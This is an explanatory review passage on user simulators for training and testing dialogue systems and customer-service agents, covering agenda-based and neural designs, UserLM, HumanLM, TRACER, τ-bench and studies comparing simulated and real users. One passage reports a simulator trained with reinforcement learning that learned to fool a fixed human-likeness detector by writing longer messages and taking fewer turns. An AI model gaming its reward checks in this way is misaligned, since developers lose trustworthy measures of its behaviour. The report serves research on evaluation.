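A system may do well with the simulator it was trained on because it has learned patterns specific to that simulator. In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues complained in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* that researchers rarely tested their trained systems on real users. An easier check is to train a system on one simulator and test it on another.

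Kreyssig and colleagues did this with their neural simulator and an agenda-based one. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019), Shi, Qian and colleagues did it with three simulators of each kind. The table gives average success rates, with Shi and colleagues' figures averaged over each set of three.

| Trained on | Tested on | Kreyssig and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
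|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based | Agenda-based | 99.5% | 84% |
| Agenda-based | Neural | 45.5% | 91% |
| Neural | Agenda-based | 94.0% | 26% |
| Neural | Neural | 96.6% | 84% |

In Kreyssig and colleagues' experiment, the systems trained on the agenda-based simulator failed when they were tested with the other kind of user, whereas in Shi and colleagues' experiment, the systems trained on neural simulators failed.

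Shi and colleagues attributed their result to gaps in the behaviour of the neural simulators, which followed the most common paths through the recorded conversations and seldom asked whether anything else was on offer. The agenda-based simulators had an explicit rule for asking this, so the systems trained on them learned to answer it. Kreyssig and colleagues attributed their result to the limited variety of the agenda-based user, and their own simulator samples its sentences at random so that its responses vary. In both cases, the systems probably failed in situations that were rare in their training. The range of situations a simulator covers may therefore matter more than whether it uses rules or a neural network.

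The policies differed much less with real users than in the swapped tests. Kreyssig and colleagues tested two policies trained on each simulator, with 250 human conversations per policy. The policies trained on the neural simulator succeeded in 91.8% and 93.4% of conversations, and those trained on the agenda-based simulator in 90.0% and 88.5%. Pooling each pair gives a gap of about 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly −0.2 to 6.9). Two of these policies had success rates of 98.0% and 71.5% when tested on the neural simulator, but 91.8% and 90.0% with people.

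One reason may be that every person had a task that some restaurant could satisfy, while simulated users sometimes asked for restaurants that did not exist. The tasks in the two earlier trials, with 40 and 36 people, also had solutions. So none of these trials was designed to test the systems on people who had to give up a constraint, as the user did after turn 2 of the booking.

Training for longer can make overfitting to a simulator worse. Kreyssig and colleagues trained systems on the neural simulator. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training conversations, the systems' scores rose from 95.4% to 96.6% when tested with that simulator, but fell from 97.3% to 94.0% when tested with the agenda-based one.

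Shi and colleagues also had 100 people try each of their six systems. The system that solved the most tasks for people, 90.6%, was trained on an agenda-based simulator that took its wording from real users' messages. It scored only 92.5% with that simulator, the second-lowest of the six systems' scores with their own simulators. The system trained on an agenda-based simulator with fixed templates scored 98.3% with its own simulator but solved only 81.4% of people's tasks. The template simulator was easier to satisfy because it worded its requests in fewer ways. The system that solved the most tasks for people also had the highest average score across all six simulators.

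A simulator that looks more human may not train a better system. Volunteers who read simulated conversations gave their highest overall rating, 4.74, to a neural simulator with template wording, and the system trained with it solved 78.1% of people's tasks. They gave 3.74 to the agenda-based simulator that had trained the best system.

### The case for the old design

A developer can inspect an agenda-based user's state at any point. If a user asks for Ethiopian food and later for Indian, the transcript alone may not show whether the user changed their mind or the simulator lost track of the goal. The stored goal shows which constraint changed and after which reply. A program can also use it to decide whether the task succeeded, without an LLM judge, by checking whether the restaurant met every constraint and the system answered every request.

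The user's behaviour is also repeatable. If a developer fixes the random choices, the simulated user always responds in the same way to the same replies from the system. The developer can then change a single probability, such as the chance of giving up a constraint, and see the effect. The goals can also be reused. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016), which simulates people booking cinema tickets, stores the goals in a file and draws one for each conversation.

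If a system handles "anything else?" badly, a developer can count how often the simulated users asked it. If they rarely did, the developer can add or adjust a rule in a rule-based simulator, but may need more data or further training to correct a neural one.

These advantages depend on someone writing the rules. The hand-set simulator in Schatzmann and Young's comparison took several months to develop and refine. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, note that the work becomes more laborious as tasks become more complex, and Shi and colleagues consider it impractical for negotiation. An agenda would be harder still to write for someone who wants help with a cover letter but does not yet know what it should say. *ARGUS* tries to keep the stack without a rule for every case by giving a language model the agenda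 as text and having the model update it.

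## How is a language model turned into a user?

A language model can continue any text, so developers don't have to write rules for what a simulated user says next. They do have to make the model continue the conversation as a user would, because most available models continue it as an assistant. Formally, a simulator assigns a probability P(u|c) to every possible next message u, where c is the conversation so far plus any information the simulator is given beforehand, such as what the user wants. Some developers shape these probabilities with an instruction alone, and others by training the model on hundreds of thousands of real conversations.

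### A role-playing instruction

The cheapest method is to tell a chatbot model that it is a user and to give it an intent, a short statement of what the user wants. For the person who wanted a PDF of a website, the prompt might read:

> You are role-playing as a human user of a chatbot. You want to make a website into a PDF. Do not be too detailed. Write your next message, or write END if you would stop here.

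Suh and colleagues call this the most widely adopted kind of role-playing simulator, because it is simple and needs no human data.

The instruction changes the model's behaviour less than one might expect. Naous and colleagues told several chatbot models to spread their requests over several messages, keep them short and make occasional typos. A detector of AI-written text still gave their opening messages an average 0–3% chance of being written by a human, compared with 90% for real users' messages. The models also rarely ended a conversation. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, gave an answer about 61% of the time, although a person who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer.

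### Personas and behavioural profiles

The developer can also add a persona to the prompt. Suh and colleagues' simulator drew one at random for each conversation, such as "Be Impatient: Expect fast, to-the-point answers". This method still needs no human data if someone invents the descriptions.

Models can overact such descriptions. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, call this directive amplification. They studied it in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, some of which include instructions about how the customer should behave. When the prompt described the customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the behavioural instructions and 514 without.

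These instructions also lowered the assistant's scores on retail tasks. Averaged over six simulator models, the assistant completed 61.4% of these tasks with the instructions and 68.4% without them. Its scores on airline tasks barely changed. The lower retail score may be accurate, since real distraught customers may also be harder to serve. But the size of the drop depended on which model played the customer, so two developers who use the same instructions with different models are running different tests.

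Zhu and colleagues replace the invented descriptions with profiles drawn from WildChat. GPT-4o read each user's messages and wrote up to 15 commands, each with examples in the user's own words. One command is to "request additional examples or options when unsatisfied", and one of its examples is "share 10 more". The examples show how far the person takes each habit, which helps keep the simulator from exaggerating it.

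They built 7,275 of these profiles and tested them on 600 conversations. An LLM judge compared each simulated user with the real one on five aspects of behaviour, and the share of matches rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way. Match rates for the other four aspects rose from about 7% to between 26% and 39%, with writing style the lowest. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played the users and judged the matches, so the result is weak evidence of how other models would use the profiles.

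A profile of this kind mostly describes how a person writes. A separate task description defines what the person wants, and the two can conflict. In one airline task, the customer is supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling the booking. When the simulator received a hesitant person's profile, the customer agreed to cancel at the first attempt. The prompt gave the profile the highest priority, which may have contributed. The prompt in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) separates the two more strictly. The profile determines how the user writes and interacts and whether they leave, while all facts come from the conversation.

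Profiles taken directly from a corpus can reproduce only the people in it. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a network compresses a user's conversation into a learned representation, then turns that representation into persona commands. The developer can also sample new representations to create users who were not in the data. Like a preference vector, the representation is inferred from behaviour, but it captures how someone converses.

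### A real opening message

A developer can also take the user's first message from a real conversation, such as a request for a PDF, and have a role-playing model write only the user's later messages. The prompt contains the role-playing instruction and the real first message.

This makes the start of the conversation realistic, including any typos and missing details. The start is important to get right because real users' first messages convey 56% of the details of their request on average, as Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. But "Can you do that for me?" was a reaction to the chatbot's answer, and with this method the role-playing model still writes all such reactions.

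### Fine-tuning on real users' messages

Developers train an assistant by having a model predict the assistant's side of many conversations. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model to predict the user's side. They released the resulting simulator, UserLM, in October 2025.

A conversation with K messages from the user gives K + 1 training examples. The PDF conversation has two such messages, so it gives three:

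| The model receives | The model learns to write |
|---|---|
| The intent | The request for a PDF |
| The intent, the request and the chatbot's steps | "Can you do that for me?" |
| The intent and the whole conversation | A marker that ends the conversation |

Training raises the sum of log P(u|c) over all the examples, where u is what the real person wrote. GPT-4o wrote the intents by summarising the real conversations, with instructions to leave out the details. A developer needs an intent to direct the simulator to a particular task, but if the intent is fully detailed, the simulator just repeats it. The training set of 343,951 WildChat conversations gave about a million examples.

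Naous and colleagues then measured how well different models predict real users' messages in PRISM, the collection of chatbot feedback described earlier. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each next word, so lower is better. UserLM, which has eight billion parameters, scored 7.4. Ordinary assistants playing the user did worse, and the larger assistant did worse than the smaller one, scoring 36.3 with eight billion parameters compared with 20.8 with one billion.

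GPT-4o also stayed in the user's role less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini (39% against 80%). When the assistant suggested changing the subject, GPT-4o kept to the user's original question 71% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 89% and UserLM 95%.

The likely reason is that assistant training rewards complete, orderly answers and going along with the other party. A user is often brief and unclear, and has to be stubborn about what they want, so a model with more thorough assistant training has more to unlearn. This would also explain why Naous and colleagues got better simulators when they started from base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no assistant training. The pattern has exceptions. GPT-4o's opening messages were more varied than GPT-4o-mini's, and in Gul and colleagues' later tests the strong GPT-5.6-Sol passed as human more often than the cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna, though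 both did so rarely.

### Why GPT-4o's score fell

GPT-4o's score as an assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user. Naous and colleagues attribute the fall to UserLM's more realistic behaviour. UserLM varied its wording more and spread its requests over anywhere from about two to seven turns, while GPT-4o as the user took between four and five and a half.

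UserLM itself may have caused part of the fall, though. It conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't meet a requirement it isn't given. UserLM also added demands that were not in the task, such as a particular name for a function. Code that uses the new name will fail a test that expects the original one, even if the code is otherwise correct. Real users also leave things out and add demands, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do so as often.

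### Keeping a fine-tuned user on task

Gul and colleagues combined realism and accuracy in a single measure, which counts a simulated conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the task's details, ends properly, avoids crude errors such as copying out the intent, and passes as human with at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 80.2% of real conversations were valid, compared with 13.0% of UserLM's and 6.7% of GPT-5.6-Sol's. GPT-5.6-Sol conveyed more of the details than UserLM (about 80% against 64%) but passed as human less often (10% of the time against 50%).

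Their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts from a fine-tuned model and continues with reinforcement learning. The reward for a conversation is

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 1 unless the conversation contains a crude error, in which case it is 0 and cancels the rest of the reward. Coverage is the share of the details that the user conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the user's messages as real and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation after conveying everything and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too early. The details used for scoring are more specific than the intent given to the simulator, so the simulator can't get full coverage by paraphrasing its prompt.

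The naturalness reward was the hardest to get right. A simulator trained against a fixed detector learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. They also tried having an LLM judge rate naturalness from 1 to 5, but only 14% of that simulator's conversations passed as human, compared with 42% when they left naturalness out of the reward.

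UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, although this fell to 12.6% for tasks with seven details. The reinforcement learning that made it more reliable may also have made it less realistic. The strictest of the three detectors, which specialises in the patterns of one simulator at a time, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% chance of being real, down from 25.3% before that training.

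### Writing a state before the message

The simulators so far are stateless, whereas others write down the user's state z before each message. The two designs are

P(u|c)  and  P(z|c) P(u|z,c)

The second expression is the probability of a particular state followed by a particular message. Summing it over all possible states gives P(u|c) again.

Suppose the assistant told a user that a film with an 18 certificate had a 12 certificate, and there is a 0.7 chance that the user now distrusts the assistant. If a distrustful user asks for a source with probability 0.6 and a trusting one with probability 0.1, the simulated user asks for a source with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

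A simulator without states could produce the same 0.45. Writing the state down is useful because a developer can read it, change it or train it separately. But a developer may not be able to tell from users' messages alone which states are correct. For example, if the chance of distrust were 0.5, and distrustful users asked for a source with probability 0.8 and other users with probability 0.1, the overall probability of a request would also be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

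### HumanLM

Wu and colleagues built HumanLM on this second design. Its prompt defines the six dimensions of the user's state:

| Dimension | What the simulator writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A general assumption about people or the world | "loyalty is earned, not owed" |
| Goal | What the message is meant to achieve | Getting further help |
| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its target | Mild irritation about the government's actions |
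| Value | What ought to matter | "fairness matters more than efficiency" |
| Stance | Agreement or disagreement with something specific | Somewhat disagrees with a carbon tax |
| Communication | Tone and structure | Blunt, with little explanation |

The prompt restricts beliefs to general assumptions, so a user's opinion on whether antibiotics cure colds would count as a stance. Trust in the assistant is not a separate dimension.

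During training, the simulator writes several versions of the user's state along one dimension. An LLM judge picks out one to three key points in the real person's reply and scores how well each state matches each point, from 0 to 1. For each state, it averages these scores and subtracts a penalty for anything in the state that the reply doesn't support. A state that matches two points at 1.0 and 0.5, with a penalty of 0.2, scores 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. Reinforcement learning then uses the final scores as rewards.

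The training rewards complete replies in the same way, but Wu and colleagues argue that this is not enough. A reply with only the emotion wrong may score the same as one with only the stance wrong, so the score doesn't indicate which to correct.

Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on six datasets, including book reviews, comments on news videos, emails and chatbot conversations. Its scores were on average 16.3% higher, in relative terms, than those of the best alternative on each dataset. The scores were still low, with HumanLM's replies averaging 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with real users' replies. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the same person might well reply differently on another day.

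The gain was smallest on the chatbot conversations, where HumanLM scored 6.08, 4.3% higher than the best alternative's 5.83. That alternative used reinforcement learning on replies alone and wrote no states, yet its replies matched real users' beliefs and emotions better than HumanLM's did (14.8 against 13.3 for belief, 15.1 against 12.8 for emotion). The case for writing states first is therefore weakest for conversations with an assistant.

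In a separate study, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post about a personal dispute and compared it with replies from HumanLM and two other simulators. Each simulator had a profile based on the person's answers to questions about their values and communication style. Participants rated HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. Each participant wrote only one reply, so the study did not test whether HumanLM can follow a person's state through a conversation.

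### Where the states come from

If someone finds an answer useless but writes "ok thanks", HumanLM's judge is given only the text and is likely to reward a state describing them as satisfied. *Thinking Alignment of Scenario-Oriented User Simulation* (2026) has a similar problem, because its training data are reconstructions of users' thoughts in 51,000 conversations.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) train a model without a judge in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. The model writes a thought, z, before predicting a person's reply, u, from the conversation so far, c. The training rewards thoughts that make the person's real reply more probable, by raising the average of log P(u|z,c) over thoughts sampled from P(z|c). This average is a lower bound on log P(u|c), the log probability of the real reply.

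Researchers trained a small model on written dialogues about everyday life. The average log-probability of the real replies, where closer to zero is better, was −3.56 before training, −1.72 after ordinary fine-tuning and −1.24 after training with thoughts. Training on an LLM judge's scores lowered it to −4.4 without thoughts and −10.2 with them, even though those scores kept rising.

This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models did worst and that training on a judge's scores helped. But each paper's main measure resembles what its preferred method was trained to improve. Wu and colleagues had a judge compare the content of the replies, while Gandhi and colleagues measured the probability of the exact words. The human tests don't resolve the disagreement either. Gandhi and colleagues had two people choose the more natural and appropriate reply, whereas Wu and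 colleagues asked people which reply was most like their own and left a fine-tuned model out of that test.

Another option is to ask users what they were thinking. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people explain why they sent each message and how they reacted to the assistant's replies. The simulator learns to write a similar private thought before each message. People can't always explain their own behaviour accurately, but their reports can include disappointment that a message like "ok thanks" doesn't show.

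### Training on whole conversations

HumanLM learns from one reply at a time, but a series of plausible replies can still lead to an implausible outcome. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator on the course of whole conversations. Its data come from customers who contacted businesses through a mobile app, and the main outcome is whether the customer leaves contact details.

Before each message, TRACER writes a short reason and an intent score, which measures how engaged and committed the customer is. After fine-tuning on 8,040 real conversations, it talks to a fixed assistant and receives a reward for ending with the same intent score as the real customer. A further reward compares the scores along the way:

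exp(−α(D + β|T* − T|)/T) × η

T and T* are the numbers of turns in the real and simulated conversations, and D is the total difference between their intent scores. The constants α and β set how heavily differences count, and η lowers the reward if the simulated customer's score hardly changes.

To calculate D, the method first lines up the two sequences, allowing for differences in pace. Suppose the real customer's scores were 2, 2, 3, 4. A simulated customer with scores of 2, 3, 4 has D = 0, because the first simulated turn can be matched with both of the real 2s, and loses reward only for being one turn shorter. A simulated customer who is fully committed from the start, with scores of 4, 4, 4, has D = 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The training also uses these differences to adjust how strongly it reinforces each message. Even in a good conversation, a turn gets less credit if the scores from that turn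 onward drift away from the real ones.

In the tests, 50.5% of the customers simulated by TRACER left their contact details, compared with 51.24% of the real customers. For general-purpose models simulating the same customers without training on these data, the rate ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%. For a version of HumanLM retrained on the data, it was 13.2%. Errors on individual customers can cancel out in an overall rate, but TRACER also matched the outcome of the particular customer it was simulating 79.2% of the time, compared with 57.4% for HumanLM.

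The reward for matching the path of the scores accounted for only a small part of this improvement. Fine-tuning alone gave the right outcome 57.6% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning without whole conversations raised this to 74.3%. The full method averaged 79.0% over five runs, compared with 77.4% without that reward.

The intent scores in the training data are also inferred from text. Claude 4.5 Sonnet assigned them after reading each conversation to the end, so a high score in the third turn may partly reflect the customer leaving a phone number in the eighth. TRACER may therefore have learned a steadier rise in commitment than the customers felt at the time.

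## How closely do simulated users match real users in ordinary tasks?

The most direct comparisons come from customer service tests in which researchers replaced the simulated customers with people and changed nothing else. Simulated customers are usually politer and more forthcoming than people, and they make an assistant look more successful than it is. Simulated users do better in studies that compare several assistants, where they often rank the assistants correctly even when their estimates of how good each one is are wrong.

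### τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, which are assistants that can take actions as well as talk. The agent works for an online shop or an airline. It must follow a written policy, and it has tools for reading and changing a database. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see.

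In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one final state of the database is correct. Here the agent must return the bottle, refund the right card, change nothing else and mention both 54.04 and 41.64. A program checks this and scores it 1 or 0, so the test needs no LLM judge.

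Because the simulated customer's wording changes with each run, Yao and colleagues also estimate the chance that an agent would succeed in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in 6 attempts out of 8, the estimate for two attempts is (6 × 5)/(8 × 7), or 54%. This measures how reliably the agent handles one model's variations on a request, and real customers' requests may vary more.

### People in the simulator's place

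Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them describe behaviour:

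- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- information pattern, such as how much the user reveals in the first two messages
- clarification, such as questions and expressions of doubt
- error reaction, such as anger, accusations and changes of approach

For each feature, a program compares the simulated users' average, M, with the human average, H:

2 × min(M, H)/(M + H) × 100

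GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3) × 100 ≈ 48.

The fifth score is based on the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and calculated this gap for each band. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each band, and an error of 0.119 gives a score of 88.1. For the sixth score, the model and the human participants answered the same survey about the agent's performance.

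| Customer played by | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

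The first row shows how well separate groups of people matched one another, which is a realistic ceiling for the simulators. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator. Communication style accounts for about 42% of its shortfall and ratings for another 23%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced people's outcomes as closely as other people did, but it ranked fourth from the bottom because its behaviour differed so much from people's. The overall index could therefore mislead a developer who needs only realistic success rates.

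Outside OpenAI's models, more capable models were not reliably more realistic. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. The four models fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human did no better, and a version of HumanLM came last with 46.9.

### What the simulated customers did differently

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and when it asked which order this was about, "I am not sure". Playing the same customer, GPT-4o answered in full sentences, then named the item, the order and the refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns instead of the human's eight. An agent that receives everything at once rarely has to ask for missing details. Across all the tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words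 or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people did, but it often hedged about requests that its instructions had made clear. Unlike a customer who can't say which order they mean, a simulated user who hedges this way gives the agent nothing to work out.

Simulated customers also adapted without complaint when something went wrong. After an airline agent pulled up the wrong booking, the human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and moved on to adding bags to another one. A program counted phrases that signal a change of approach, and found them in 19.1% of GPT-4o's messages and 8.4% of people's. It counted them anywhere in a conversation, so some had nothing to do with an error.

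The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one. It was lower with the four specialised models, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complex instructions.

The ratings were inflated too. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and its willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher than people rated theirs on a five-point scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had failed, so the 63.6% doesn't measure how many customers were satisfied.

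Asking for more realistic behaviour did not solve the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real users. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from their 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

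### Averages and assigned customers

The behavioural scores compare averages over populations. Suppose each real customer is polite in about half of their messages. A simulator in which half the customers are always polite and the other half never are would get a perfect score for politeness, although none of its customers would resemble a real one.

Averages can also hide the fact that a simulated customer wants the wrong thing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different team (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted ten faults in a simulator, such as swapping the user's goal for another or telling the user to approve broken work. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did not reliably detect any of them. The test used sessions in which people made things such as web apps and games, so the index might do better on the customer-service tasks it was designed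 around.

The human participants were playing assigned customers, each with a name, a request and a set of preferences to follow, and they lost nothing if they didn't get a refund. A language model screened out participants who played the part badly, and in a check against one author's judgments it rejected 6 of 40 acceptable conversations. Since people and models received the same tasks, the comparison shows how differently they play a customer, but real customers may be vaguer, angrier or more persistent than either.

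### Four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. Over the 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake this gap of nearly 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

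They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups, and gave each person four of 18 tasks. They had chosen these tasks by running each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and taking three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design.

The agent's overall success rate with American participants, 45.2%, was close to its rate with simulated customers, but errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out. When tasks were grouped by difficulty, the gap averaged 15.1 points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had always failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. Some of the gap on the tasks it always failed may be bad luck, since a task with a true success rate of 15% would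 fail all five runs 44% of the time. Luck is less likely to explain the gap on the tasks with three successes, which are near the middle of the range.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
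| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, though the group at 33.4% had only 22 people. All the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black and all the speakers of Standard American English were white, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

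Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyans and made almost no difference for Nigerians.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. The user alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy when people needed it to notice misunderstandings.

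### A good shopping assistant and a bad one

Both studies tested people and simulated customers with only one agent, so they show that the success rates are off but not whether simulated users respond to a better or worse agent as people do. Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google (2026) designed a dataset to test this, *ConvApparel*, with 4,146 conversations from 897 paid participants who shopped for clothes as if for themselves. A random fifth of the shopping tasks went to a bad assistant, which misread keywords, digressed into trivia and searched the catalogue poorly. The participants did not know that there were two assistants. Afterwards they reviewed each turn and reported how they had felt. They reported frustration more often with the bad assistant (0.16 on average, against 0.06 with the good one).

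The researchers then tested three simulators. One had only a prompt, one also received three similar human conversations at each turn, and one was fine-tuned on the human conversations. They used three tests of realism:

1. Compare the overall statistics of simulated and human conversations, such as their length and how often the user accepts a recommendation.
2. Train a classifier to tell simulated conversations from human ones.
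3. Give the simulator data from the good assistant only, then have it talk to the bad one and check whether its behaviour shifts as people's did.

Meshi and colleagues call the third test counterfactual validation. It matters because developers use simulators to try out new assistants, which are not in the simulators' data.

The two simulators with human data came closer to people on most of the statistics, but no simulator passed the second test. The classifier was 99% accurate and gave simulated conversations an average 0.4% chance of being human. A simple program that looked only at single words and pairs of words was 92% accurate, so word choice alone was enough to identify most simulated conversations.

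The third test went better. With the bad assistant, the simulators that had human data became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, although that data covered only the good assistant. The simulator with only a prompt stayed unnaturally polite and patient, according to *ConvApparel*, Google's own summary of the work (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). Simulated users can therefore be easy to recognise as artificial and still react to poor service in roughly the right direction.

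The evidence for frustration is indirect, because an LLM judge inferred it from the text. The judge's satisfaction ratings agreed well with those of human observers (a rank correlation of 0.58) but poorly with what the shoppers reported (0.17). The human observers' ratings agreed no better with the shoppers' reports (0.16). The study also tested only one kind of bad assistant.

### Nine assistants

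*SimulatorArena* extends the comparison to nine assistants, which either tutored people in mathematics or helped them write documents. Dou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a profile of each person from their real conversation, covering habits such as message length and how readily the person asked for clarification. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well ratings from the simulated conversations agreed with people's ratings. The correlation is 1 if two sets of scores put everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

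For tutoring, profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77, and for document writing from 0.55 to 0.70. These figures cover 27 groups, one for each assistant at each of three levels of difficulty or with each of three types of document. The picture changes at other scales:

| Tutoring ratings compared across | Without profiles | With profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Individual conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 |
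| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The simulator without profiles already put the nine tutors in almost the right order. Even with profiles, the simulated conversations indicated little about how any particular person's conversation had gone. For document writing, the correlation across the nine assistants was only 0.37 with the full profile. People had rated seven of those assistants between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10, so there was hardly any difference among them for the simulator to reproduce.

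Two features of the method probably make the profiles look better than they are. First, the figure of 0.77 comes from the best of about ten versions of the simulator that Dou and colleagues tried on the same conversations. Second, if a poor tutor made someone terse and unsure, the profile could record this as the person's habit, and the simulated user would then behave the same way with that tutor. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues considered a similar problem serious enough to include among their ten planted faults.

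### Ranking assistants and predicting their success

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high when every score is wrong. Dou and colleagues later had their best tutoring simulator test 18 assistants, some of which had also tutored people on a similar mix of problems. The table shows five of these. (The version of GPT-4o in the simulated test was newer.)

| Assistant | Rating from people | Simulated rating | People's correct answers | Simulated correct answers |
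|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.41 | 8.84 | 78% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 65% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 50% | 46% |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 79% | 51% |

Simulated users' ratings put these five assistants in the same order as real users' ratings, although the simulated rating for GPT-4o mini is a full point too high. The simulation ranked the assistants badly by the share of students who reached the right answer, placing Phi-3 medium fourth when it came first with real students.

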